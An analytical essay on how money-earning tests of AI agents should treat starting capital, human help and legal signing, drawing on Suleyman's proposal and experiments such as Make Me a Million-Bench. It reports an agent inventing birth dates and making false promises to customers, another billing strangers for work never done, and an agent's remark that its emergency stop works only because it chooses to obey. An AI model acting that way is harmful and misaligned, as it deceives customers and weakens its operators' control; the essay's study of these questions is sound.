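# Rules for starting capital, human help and intervention in money-earning tests of AI agents

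## What money-earning tests are and which rules decide their result

In a money-earning test, someone gives an AI agent real or simulated money and judges the agent by how much it makes. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email address or a bank account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent running a shop looks up suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and handles complaints for days or months.

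To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. The result of a money-earning test therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how one of the company's Claude models ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to take in at once, so the scaffold included tools for keeping notes. It also let the model search the web, send messages and set prices. Anthropic attributed many of the agent's mistakes to insufficient scaffolding. For a second phase, it added tools for payment links and reminders, and a second agent to manage the shopkeeper.

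Researchers more often measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, so scores can overstate real ability. A stranger's decision to pay for something is harder to optimise for. But it also depends on luck, fashion and the season, which is one reason the rules of these tests matter so much.

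### Suleyman's challenge and its variants

The best-known proposal comes from Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and head of Microsoft AI, who wanted a successor to the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine counts as intelligent if a person exchanging text with it cannot tell that it is a machine. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from an investment of $100,000. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, all "with minimal oversight", though a human would still approve some steps and sign the papers.

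Press reports of his book *The Coming Wave* had described the same test a few weeks earlier in 2023, as a fairly specific e-commerce task. In Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, the AI must devise an original product, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale. A Bloomberg account, quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, adds that the AI would find the factory on a site like Alibaba and list the item on Amazon or Walmart.com.

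By January 2026, Suleyman had broadened the test. In a post on X, he asked, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the post, and Agarwal (2026) reported it on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The new wording adds "legally" and drops the retail platform, the product and the limit of a few months. An agent that traded shares or sold consulting could pass under this wording, but it would have failed to follow the 2023 instruction, however much it earned. In an interview reported in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Suleyman reduced the test further, to whether an agent can "deliver a 10X return on investment".

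The difference matters because people already dispute whether an AI has passed. Metatrends, a newsletter for entrepreneurs, credits Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024, with passing. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and the value of its wallet rose above $1 million. One could argue that this twentyfold gain is a pass under the 2026 wording, but not under the 2023 wording, because Truth Terminal designed no product and sold nothing on a retail platform. Even under the looser 2026 wording, it is unclear whether the market value of a wallet counts as money made, and how much of the gain came from the publicity that a famous backer brings.

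### What the wording leaves open

Neither version specifies what to count. To "make $1 million" might mean $1 million in sales or $1 million in profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the 2023 target as $1 million in profit, but turning $100,000 into $1 million requires only $900,000 in profit. Tests that have been run do specify a measure. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a vending-machine business, scores agents by their final bank balance. The company's later test with real businesses ranks agents by profit, not revenue, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

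One version of the test sets a loose time limit, and the other sets none. Going from $100,000 to $1 million in six months means growing the money by about 47 percent every month, which hardly any business does. With no deadline, an agent could pass by waiting, because money in an ordinary fund growing at 7 percent a year increases tenfold in about 34 years. Hackaday (2023) made this objection early, suggesting that a spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds could probably do the job. Hackaday also asked how often the AI would have to succeed, and a commenter on Language Log asked how many failed products it might have before and after a single hit. A run is one attempt by one agent under one set of rules, from start to stop. Suleyman does not say whether a pass means one success in one run or one success in fifty runs.

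Compute cost, the cost of running the model during the test, can exceed everything else. In the experiment behind Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents held $2,100 between them and used about $2,800 worth of model time, which did not come out of their accounts. A test that leaves out compute cost measures whether the agent can trade at a profit if running it is free.

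Suleyman seems to fix only the starting capital, the money the agent may spend when the test begins. An agent's starting resources also include anything else the tester supplies, such as accounts, computing, set-up work, publicity or even a finished product. The agent in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* began with $350 and an app that was already on sale in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. Suleyman also doesn't list permitted tools, so one tester might provide a browser and another a computer with administrator rights. The term "minimal oversight" is also unclear, since it could mean one signature or a daily meeting.

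An invented case shows how these gaps can change the result. Suppose an agent starts with $100,000, designs a folding desk lamp and sells it online. After seven months it has $1,030,000 in the bank and no debts. By the 2026 wording it has passed, with $30,000 to spare. If the target is a profit of $1 million, it has failed by $70,000. If the tester subtracts $45,000 for running the model, the balance drops to $985,000 and the agent fails. It also fails if the deadline is six months, when the account held $760,000. If the test counts sales instead of profit, the agent passed in month four, when it already owed most of the sales money to the factory.

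Other rules could also change the result of this run, even with the same lamp, agent and customers. In week seven, the factory would deal only with a person on a video call, so one of the tester's staff took the call and read out what the agent had written. A tester who forbids all help would have ended the run there. Suppose also that this was the fourth attempt, after three that each lost the whole stake. Counting all four, $400,000 became $1,030,000, a little over two and a half times the money.

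### The conditions of real tests

A money-earning test doesn't require $100,000. Information Age describes an early one, HustleGPT, in which the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a $100 budget in March 2023 and followed its instructions, starting by buying a web address. Later testers gave the agent tools to act itself. The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and compete for the most profit. The account of its conditions below is based on Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

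| Test | Starting capital | Length | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated money | One simulated year | None; the whole business is a simulation |
| Project Vend, first phase | An opening balance, sum unpublished | About a month | Physical work for an hourly fee; answers to questions free |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350 | 24 hours | Set-up beforehand: a live app, a computer, a bank account and email |
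| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each | 72 hours | Set-up beforehand: a computer, a bank account, payment and email services |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business | 77 hours | None by rule, though agents could file requests with a human |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because accounts of the same test disagree. Fortune (2026) described the premise of Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, as an AI running a business "with no human input". Kapoor and colleagues, in their survey of such experiments, list the human role as "monitoring". Yet Anthropic told the agent in its instructions that people at Andon Labs, an evaluation company and its partner in the project, would restock and inspect the machine for a fee. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without the agent's knowledge. Faisal reports that the rules of Make Me a Million-Bench allowed no human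 help, but also that agents passed some tasks to a human.

"Help" covers several different acts. A human proxy does something the agent cannot legally or physically do. Andon Labs acted as a proxy in Stockholm when it signed the lease on a café before handing the café to an agent to run, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Because the signature came before the agent took over, it counts among the café's starting resources. An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the agent knows, can do or does next. Some interventions are nudges, which give advice, a reminder or encouragement without doing the work. Others are restarts, which start the agent again after it has stopped, either from saved notes or from nothing. An operator may also impose a safety halt to prevent or end harm to other people.

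Much of the argument about human help concerns incidental obstacles, which are barriers that stop the agent but are not part of the ability being tested. The usual example is a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Whether a barrier is incidental depends on what the tester set out to measure, which varies between testers.

### What a tester may want to learn

Some testers want to know what an agent does without human help. Anthropic ran Project Vend partly for this reason, saying that the economic use of AI models is limited by how long they can work without human intervention. It added that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without people would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". In such tests, any human rescue spoils the measurement, and the typical run matters more than the best one.

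Other testers want to measure the most an agent can do when obstacles are removed. Kapoor and colleagues defend this aim by arguing that what AI manages today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and that companies and governments need the warning. Human help improves this kind of measurement, because if a CAPTCHA stops a capable agent early on, the recorded failure shows little about what else the agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues concede, however, that a single success under good conditions may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

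A business owner wants to know whether the agent is worth its cost. Human intervention matters little to the owner as long as the human's hours count as a cost. If an agent clears $5,000 before compute and staff time, but the compute costs $3,000 and employees spend 60 hours on it at $50 an hour, the owner loses $1,000. Anthropic described a similar standard when it wrote that AI need not be perfect for companies to adopt it, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

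Suleyman's column mixes these purposes. He wrote that he wanted to know what an AI can do, which suggests he meant the most it can achieve. He then drew conclusions about jobs and about companies with "only a small team of human managers", and those conclusions depend on cost and on how the agent usually performs. His stated aim therefore does not settle how much help to allow.

There are four views on what human help to allow. Suleyman would let a human sign and approve while the AI does the work. A stricter view is that nobody should help once the test has begun, and Faisal reports that Make Me a Million-Bench uses this rule. Kapoor and colleagues would have humans clear incidental obstacles and record when, why and how they did it. The fourth view is that the agent should pay for help or get a limited amount of it, as in Project Vend, where the agent could hire people by the hour for physical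 work.

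## The view that a human may sign and approve while the AI does the work

In his 2023 column, Suleyman has a human approve various points, open a bank account and "actually sign on the dotted line", while the AI does the rest of the work. He expected companies to adopt much the same split, with a few human managers to "oversee, double-check, implement". "Implement" fits this split badly, because implementing a plan is work that would otherwise fall to the AI.

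Suleyman does not explain why the human should keep these jobs. The best reason is that the law, not a lack of ability, keeps the AI from doing them. A fifteen-year-old who runs a profitable online shop may need a parent to open the bank account, but we wouldn't say the parent made the money. A test that failed an AI for having no passport would measure its legal status instead of its skill.

Suleyman could also have justified human approval on technical or safety grounds. In 2023 developers were still connecting AI models to banking systems, and he thought a pause would probably be needed before anyone ran such a system live. But new products have since closed much of the technical gap, and safety is a reason to supervise an agent whether or not it is being tested. Only the legal argument would make this kind of human help fair in a test, so it matters whether the law actually bars the agent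 from signing or approving things itself.

### What the law reserves for people

Rules against money laundering require American banks to check who their customers are. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, and also a date of birth for an individual. The bank must also be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. A company can be a customer, and can prove that it exists with documents such as its articles of incorporation. An AI model cannot be a customer because it has no taxpayer number and no legal existence.

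But the rule concerns whose account it is, and somebody else may fill in the form. Under FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, when an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, the bank must identify the person who will own the account. When an adult opens an account for a child, who lacks legal capacity, the bank identifies the adult. The manual was presumably written with human agents in mind, but the same reasoning seems to cover software. If an AI completes an application for a company, the company is the customer, and if a person opens an account "for" an AI, the person is the customer.

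Signatures are less of a barrier than Suleyman's column implies. The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, is almost identical.

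A contract normally requires that the parties intend to make one, which is a problem if no human knew about it. According to the official comments to the Act, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Their examples are simple ones, in which an online bookseller's website confirms an order and a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier. But the drafters also thought that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. New York's own statute does not mention electronic agents, but the federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made through them as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

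In most of the United States, then, an AI can agree to a supply contract without a human signing anything. But the Act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, so a landlord or a factory can still insist that a person sign on paper. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that agents can "probably" bind the people they act for, but that individuals may be able to get out of a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that under English law, by contrast, an AI system cannot be a party to a contract, and that a sale it concludes binds a business only if the system acted within its actual or apparent authority.

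An AI cannot be held liable for its mistakes. Under the Act's prefatory note, the user of the machine is responsible for its deals, whether or not a human reviewed them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that someone who gives a login to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible to the bank for what that party does with it. For commercial payments, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure in advance. If the bank then follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it.

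The law is less settled when the user blames the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that the instructions implicitly required a usable ticket, and a court would have to look at what the user asked for and what records exist. The user can't sue the agent itself because, as Proskauer points out, AI tools are not legal persons and so cannot be liable, unlike a human agent who acts without authority.

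A tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to escape liability for its chatbot, treating the chatbot as a tool and as part of the airline's own website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*. Companies also write terms that make users responsible for what an agent does. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot's subscribers are legally responsible for the phone calls the agent makes for them, including compliance with laws on recording and robocalls.

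The legal argument therefore supports only part of Suleyman's division of labour. A person or company must be behind the business, and somebody must prove who that is. But the law seldom requires a human signature on an ordinary trading contract, and these rules don't require a human to approve each purchase. Owners want to approve purchases because they bear the losses, which is a good reason but not a legal one.

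### What account products still require of a person

In April 2026 the financial technology company Meow began offering business accounts that an AI agent can apply for and run. The launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), lists identity checks among the things an agent can complete. Meow's other pages describe the agent's role more narrowly. *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* describes a three-step application. The agent first signs up with an email address and retrieves the passcode from the inbox, then collects and submits details of the business. Finally, the human owner receives a link and completes the identity check.

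Meow's *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* also tells a person to have ready a tax number letter, articles of incorporation and photo identification for each authorised signer. Another Meow page, *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself*, answers "No" to the question of whether an agent can bypass human verification. This marketing page describes the regulations as stricter than the customer-identification rule is on its own. Under that rule, a company can prove its identity with documents, and the bank has to look into the individuals who control the account only if other methods fail. But banks have other duties under the money-laundering laws, and in practice Meow verifies a person.

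After the identity check, whether a human is needed depends on the account's settings. According to Crawford, the agent can request a payment, but by default a person must approve it, for example by text message. The owner can switch wire transfers on or off, cap daily spending and limit each transaction. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* also describes approval as the default. Crawford also promises that the owner stays involved in "any movement of funds", but according to the marketing page, an agent with the right key can run the account autonomously. Those statements are hard to reconcile, so a tester who uses such an account should publish the settings.

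Ant International, a payments company, went further in September with a business account that an AI agent can hold, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant checks the agent's identity, monitors what it does and lets the business step in. It also covers all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. With this guarantee, the owner has less reason to approve every payment, although it would not cover losses from an agent that understood its instructions but bought the wrong stock.

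Large American banks, by contrast, have refused to let outside agents move customers' money. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said so within one week in October, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking one such agent, Meta's Muse, dozens of times a week. Authorised connections could still read balances. Days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that unvetted agents were getting into accounts anyway and that banks were hurrying to contain the risk.

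These are company policies, which can change faster than the law. Because they differ between companies, two testers with the same agent could need very different amounts of human help. A tester whose bank blocks outside agents needs a person to make each payment, while a tester with a more permissive account may need a person only at the start.

### Four kinds of human act

Human help for an agent can be divided into four kinds: proving identity, doing physical work, giving permission and exercising judgement. Proving identity usually happens once, before trading begins, and is the same however capable the agent is. For example, a person who shows a passport to a bank does not help the agent choose better products.

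Physical work is also fairly harmless if the person does only what the agent asks. In Anthropic's office shop, people restocked the shelves, but the agent had to decide what to stock. Suleyman's column barely mentions this kind of help, because in his version paid factories and shipping companies do the physical work. Help with judgement does the most harm, because a person who picks the product or sets the price is doing what the test should measure, and Suleyman plainly wants the AI to do that work.

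Permission lies between these, and one act can belong to several kinds at once. Someone who signs a lease proves who the tenant is and gives permission for the deal. If the same person reads the lease first and rejects it because the rent is too high, they are also exercising judgement. Other permissions involve almost no judgement. In one 2026 experiment, the agent asked its owner to click "Publish" on a product page because the sales platform, Gumroad, no longer let software do so. The owner did not have to assess whether the product would sell.

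Approving purchases is the hard case, because a human's vetoes alone can turn a failing agent into a profitable one. Suppose an agent proposes ten purchases, of which four would each gain $500 and six would each lose $500. If all ten go ahead, the business loses $1,000. If a human must approve each purchase and vetoes four of the losers, the business makes $1,000 from the remaining six. By Suleyman's description the AI still did all the work, but the human's vetoes improved the result by $2,000.

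A less shrewd approver who vetoes three losers and one winner would still bring the business to break-even. An approver who vetoes four proposals at random would cut the expected loss to $600, because each purchase loses $100 on average and the business would make only six. Random vetoes would likewise reduce a good agent's expected profit, because it would make fewer profitable purchases. So when a shrewd human vetoes four losers, $400 of the $2,000 improvement comes from making fewer purchases and $1,600 from knowing which ones to stop.

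Some approvers check purchases more carefully than others, and the same approver may become more or less careful during a run. Proskauer warns that people who grow used to an AI tool may start to approve its transactions without checking them properly. The rule "a human approves purchases" could therefore describe a test in which the human catches the agent's mistakes every day, or one in which the human approves everything without looking. A refusal can also influence purchases beyond the one it blocks, because the agent may learn from it. For example, an agent that remembers three vetoes on mugs may stop proposing them.

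### Limiting the approver to legality

A defender of Suleyman's view can reply that the tester can instruct the approver to check only whether a proposed act is lawful and to allow every lawful one, however foolish. If all ten purchases in the example are lawful, all ten go ahead and the business loses $1,000. If one of the four winners is a batch of counterfeit trainers, the approver blocks it and the loss grows to $1,500. That is the right result, because the test's 2026 wording requires the agent to make the money "legally".

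This reply largely works, and an outsider can check the record to see whether the approver obeyed. The approver should have let through every lawful proposal, so stopping a lawful purchase is a breach. It also helps if the approver refuses without giving advice. An approver who says only "refused as unlawful" gives the agent less help than one who adds that nobody buys trainers in that colour.

This rule is hard to apply because legality is often a matter of degree, for example when an advertisement exaggerates or a toy might not meet a safety standard. A nervous approver could block half of the marketing that a relaxed one would allow. The approver may also be the person who has to pay. If the owner can see that a $20,000 order of garden furniture will never sell, it is hard to expect them to follow a rule against stopping it. Testers who use this rule should probably choose an approver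 who isn't spending their own money.

Test designers can also set the owner's limits before the test starts. Goodwin advises companies to define in advance what kinds of transaction an agent may make, up to what amount, with which merchants and when, and to require confirmation for unusual ones. Fixed limits still involve human judgement. A cap of $2,000 per order, for example, would stop the garden furniture purchase. But the judgement is the same for every agent in the test, readers can see it, and nobody can adjust it after noticing which purchases look bad. Goodwin's confirmation step, however, brings back a human who decides case by case.

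### From HustleGPT to experiments where the human only supplies accounts

Four months before Suleyman's column, HustleGPT used almost the reverse of his division of labour. GPT-4 planned how to spend the $100, and Jackson Fall provided the identity, the permission and nearly all of the labour. This was reasonable because the chatbot could not open a browser or pay a bill. But a person who carries out a plan settles many details that the plan leaves open, and Fall also worked in public, which brought attention that an unknown shop would not have had.

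Suleyman seems to have had this limitation in mind when he wrote that GPT-4 was good at outlining a strategy and drafting copy, but that his test would require much more. By 2026 hobbyists could run something closer to what he described. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an agent called Tally that sells a $39 guide to running a business like its own. The blogger vesper_finch's *I Let an AI Agent Try to Make Money Autonomously* reports on an agent that built a tool for finding mispriced bets on prediction markets and put it on sale for $29. *I'm an AI That Was Given $0 and Told to Make $1M*, posted by the developer ryuno2525 (2026), is an agent's account of building a dozen small software products. In Operation Talon's *Day 9 First Sale*, an owner who cannot code gave an agent a mission brief and a computer that runs all day.

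| Experiment | Money available | What the person supplied | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Unattended | $100 | Accounts and a prepaid card | No revenue by day 2 of 60 |
| vesper_finch | $70 | Bank and platform accounts; five tasks on the first day | No revenue on day 1 |
| ryuno2525 | No budget; $7.99 spent with approval | Access keys, a payment account and approval of spending | No revenue after 22 days |
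| Operation Talon | $200 | A computer and a mission brief | First sale by day 9 of 90 |

The experiments suggest that a tester can keep the human's share small. The five human tasks that vesper_finch counted all concerned accounts or logins. The agent did the market research, wrote the software and published two articles without help. In the experiment that ryuno2525 posted, the agent needed permission for any spending, and in 22 days it spent money once, on a web address. The human had only one chance to use the veto, so it cannot have changed the result much.

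Running Unattended shows how a fixed limit can replace approval. The owner set up the accounts that an AI legally cannot open, handed over a prepaid card and left the agent to choose the product, price and customers. The agent wrote on the site that it is actually limited by the $100 on the card and the narrow permissions on its accounts. It also wrote that its emergency stop, a file named STOP, works only because it chooses to obey the file.

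None of these agents had earned much, and the lack of a human signature was rarely the reason. ryuno2525's agent could build a working product in about 45 minutes but couldn't get people to visit it. Social networks suspended its account or removed its posts, and all 24 checkout sessions on its payment pages expired without a payment. The agent was partly at fault, because its free accessibility checker had 543 downloads but the link for buying the full report led back to the free results. A human approver who checked only legality would have let that mistake through, though one with business sense might have caught it.

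This is weak evidence about what agents can earn. The budgets are tiny, two of the reports cover only the first day or two, and the agents wrote several of the accounts, in at least one case on the same page as the product they were selling. Operation Talon's first sale shows that an agent can earn something, but one sale is far from a profit. The small sums also make it easy for the owner not to intervene. Losing $100 on a prepaid card matters little, but Suleyman's tester would be watching an agent spend $100,000.

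## The view that nobody should help once the test has begun

Even an approver who checks only legality can see the business losing money and has the power to stop it. The simplest remedy is to have no approver. On this view, the tester prepares the test, starts the agent and then gives it no help until the run ends, however often it asks and however badly it trades. The tester can still halt the run for safety, because that stops the agent instead of helping it.

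The best argument for a ban on help is that it makes clear who earned the money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports about a shop that Andon Labs handed to an agent called Luna, along with $100,000. By September 2026, $60,000 remained. Luna deals with suppliers and keeps track of deliveries, while human clerks do the physical work. One clerk, Felix, told a reporter, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also asked him more than once to pick up a loose coaster, which is actually an electrical cover built into the floor. If the shop ever makes a profit, it will be hard to say how much of it Luna earned, whereas a profit or loss made without human help can be attributed to the agent and its scaffold.

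A ban also makes it easier to compare models. No person takes part in Vending-Bench 2, and Andon Labs averages each model's result over five runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,515, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 $10,937. The two Claude models are only $245 apart, and the margin of error on each figure is more than $1,000. One good pricing tip from a person to either of them could have been worth more than the difference between them.

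People will probably give more help to an agent that often gets stuck or asks for it, which would make weak and strong models look more alike than they are. A ban on help during the test removes this distortion. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because any help is a breach and nobody has to decide which kinds are allowed.

Finally, a ban on help suits what Andon Labs wants to find out. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the company has spent about two years asking when AI systems will be able to acquire real-world resources by themselves. It built its first vending simulation as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities. One of its worries is that an AI with the wrong goals could earn money and spend it on something its owners never wanted. Such an AI could not count on a friendly tester to fill in its forms, so a test that allows such help might overstate what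 it could do.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench on 5 December 2026. Faisal reports that it tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 per business, for a total of $15,000 across the three models. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

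They ran on Pion, the platform that Andon Labs built for its own agent-run businesses. Each business started with a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payment processing, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also create sub-agents to work under them. Andon Labs set rules of conduct, including a ban on cold outreach. Fable's five businesses included Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow, Astra's included Shack Atlas and Nolan Drawing Office, and Neon's included Giltpost and ClearLoad.

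| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 excluding compute costs, which Andon Labs did not publish. Astra came first because the test ranks models by average profit and Astra spent very little, including only $65 per business on advertising. According to 新智元, Andon Labs commented that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable.

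Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from same-day funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). But the funeral business had only two customers. Andon Labs lists its loss as $503, the largest of all 15, so the business must have spent about $840.

All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, against about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 1.7 percent, Fable's 11 sales would have taken roughly 650 clicks. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, or about $1,640 in revenue at Fable's average price of $63. Fable's costs were about $1,710, so it would still have made a small loss, even before the cost of delivering the extra orders. This rough calculation fits Andon Labs' conclusion that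 these models cannot yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close.

The results also show that a little help could have changed the ranking. Fable lost $566 more than Astra over its five businesses. A person who talked Fable out of the funeral business at the start would have saved it $503, most of that gap. Two such suggestions could have put Fable first, and the ranking would then have partly measured the person's business sense.

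### What "no human help" meant

It is unclear whether Andon Labs ruled out all human help. Faisal reports that help was banned, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it. He also writes that Neon completed tasks that the other two models "sent to a human", which suggests that Fable asked for help too. He does not say what the agents wanted, who received the requests or whether anyone granted them. 新智元 describes the agents as finding ideas, building websites and buying adverts themselves, and doesn't mention the requests. In introducing the test, Andon Labs says that the AIs "come up with their own business ideas", but doesn't say what people may do for them.

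The ban and the requests are compatible if Andon Labs refused or ignored every request. In that case, the requests only mark where Astra would not or could not continue alone. Staff may instead have done some paperwork for the agents but given no business advice, which would make the test closer to Suleyman's version than to a ban.

Whether a person helped hardly matters for Astra, because it sold nothing. Help cannot have raised its revenue and at most saved it some money. The question matters more for Fable, which made 11 sales. If a person completed a sign-up that one of those sales depended on, that person deserves some of the credit. Faisal counts only Astra's requests for help, so we don't know how many Fable made.

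Even a refused request can affect the result. Astra made 21 requests in 77 hours, an average of one every three hours and 40 minutes. If it paused a business each time to wait for an answer, it lost trading time that an agent expecting no help would have used. A tester who bans help should therefore tell the agents at the start that nobody will answer.

A strict ban also stops people from explaining the tester's own rules. Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours, and Astra read this rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. One sentence from Andon Labs might have cleared up the misunderstanding without giving Astra any advice on running a business. In an exam, if one candidate asks what an unclear question means, the invigilator explains it to the whole room. A tester could likewise keep the comparison fair by sending every clarification to every agent.

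### False birth dates and refused terms

The more serious problem for a ban is that websites repeatedly ask agents to prove or state who they are. Of the three models in Make Me a Million-Bench, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon twice made up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it also promised customers things it did not yet have.

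A ban on human help can reward an agent for lying. Some sign-up forms ask for a birth date, which an agent doesn't have. The agent can invent one, do without the account, or ask a person what to do. A ban removes the last option, so only an agent that lies gets the account, and any money the account brings in counts towards its score.

Suppose two agents are equally good at business, but only one is willing to invent a birth date. Each runs five businesses, three of which need an account on a marketplace that requires one. A business makes $200 if it has any account it needs and loses $50 if it doesn't. The lying agent makes $1,000. The honest agent makes $400 from two businesses and loses $150 on the other three, for a total of $250. A reader of the results would think the lying agent was four times as good, although the two differ only in their willingness to lie.

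Honesty was not visibly a handicap in Make Me a Million-Bench. Neon, which invented the dates, came last, and Fable made nearly all the sales despite its refusal. Faisal doesn't say which accounts Neon wanted or whether they earned it anything. But a test in which every business loses money is poorly suited to detecting such a handicap, because an agent that misses out on an account may also avoid a loss. If each fully equipped business in the example loses $200 instead of making $200, the lying agent loses $1,000 and the honest one only $550. The honest agent then wins, but again not because it is better at business. Honesty becomes a handicap once agents can trade at a profit, which Andon Labs thinks they are close to doing.

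Astra's refusal is harder to judge than Fable's, because accepting terms of service doesn't always involve a false statement. Under the contract law of most American states, Astra could probably have accepted ordinary terms if Andon Labs had authorised it to, but Faisal does not say whether Andon Labs had. Some websites, though, require the user to be an adult or forbid automated accounts, and an agent that clicks "I agree" on those terms is making a false claim or a promise it is already breaking. Without knowing which terms Astra refused, we can't tell whether it was being scrupulous or timid, and a ban on human help penalises it in both cases.

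Developers would presumably optimise their models for a ranking of money-earning agents, as they do for other benchmarks. If agents that invent identities score higher, training for the score may make models invent them more readily. That would conflict with Andon Labs' aims, since it started testing business ability partly because it worried about AIs that people can't trust with money.

One reply is that an AI with bad goals would lie on forms, so a tester worried about such an AI wants to know how much lying helps it earn. That is a fair reason to let an agent face the forms alone, but the score then depends on both what the agent can do and what it is willing to do. If Fable earns little because it refuses to lie, the low score does not show that a dishonest AI with Fable's skills would earn little. To find out how much such an AI would earn, the tester would need a version of Fable that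 lies.

Another reply is that the tester can punish false statements, for example by disqualifying the agent. Testers already need some such rule. In the experiment in which seven agents ran businesses for 72 hours, one sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, according to Bottleneck Labs, and no sensible tester would count such money as earned. But disqualification removes the reward for lying only if somebody notices the lie. False invoices are easy to notice because strangers complain about them, while a made-up birthday is easy to miss among thousands of actions. Even if the tester catches every lie, the honest agent still cannot open the account.

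A defender of the ban could also say that an honest agent should choose a business that doesn't need the account. This is partly right, because people in business often work around obstacles, and Fable shows that an agent can refuse to lie and still find customers. But a human founder can fill in the birth-date box truthfully, so if the aim is to compare agents with people, a ban makes the agent's job harder in a way that has nothing to do with business.

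### Supplying identity documents before the start

The better reply is that the tester can supply everything in advance. Make Me a Million-Bench did part of this by providing bank accounts and payment processing. Bottleneck Labs likewise gave the agent in its 24-hour test a Meow bank account holding $250, a virtual card with another $100 and a new email address. A tester could go further by naming a real person who is responsible for the accounts and giving the agent that person's name, birth date and phone number, along with written permission to use these details and to accept ordinary terms on the company's behalf.

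This would have solved Fable's problem on forms that require the details of the person responsible for the account, since Fable could have entered a true date. Astra would also have known what it had the authority to accept. This arrangement would not help with websites that require a live face on camera or that ban all automated accounts. No agent can honestly join a site that bans automated accounts, so the fair rule is that every agent must do without it.

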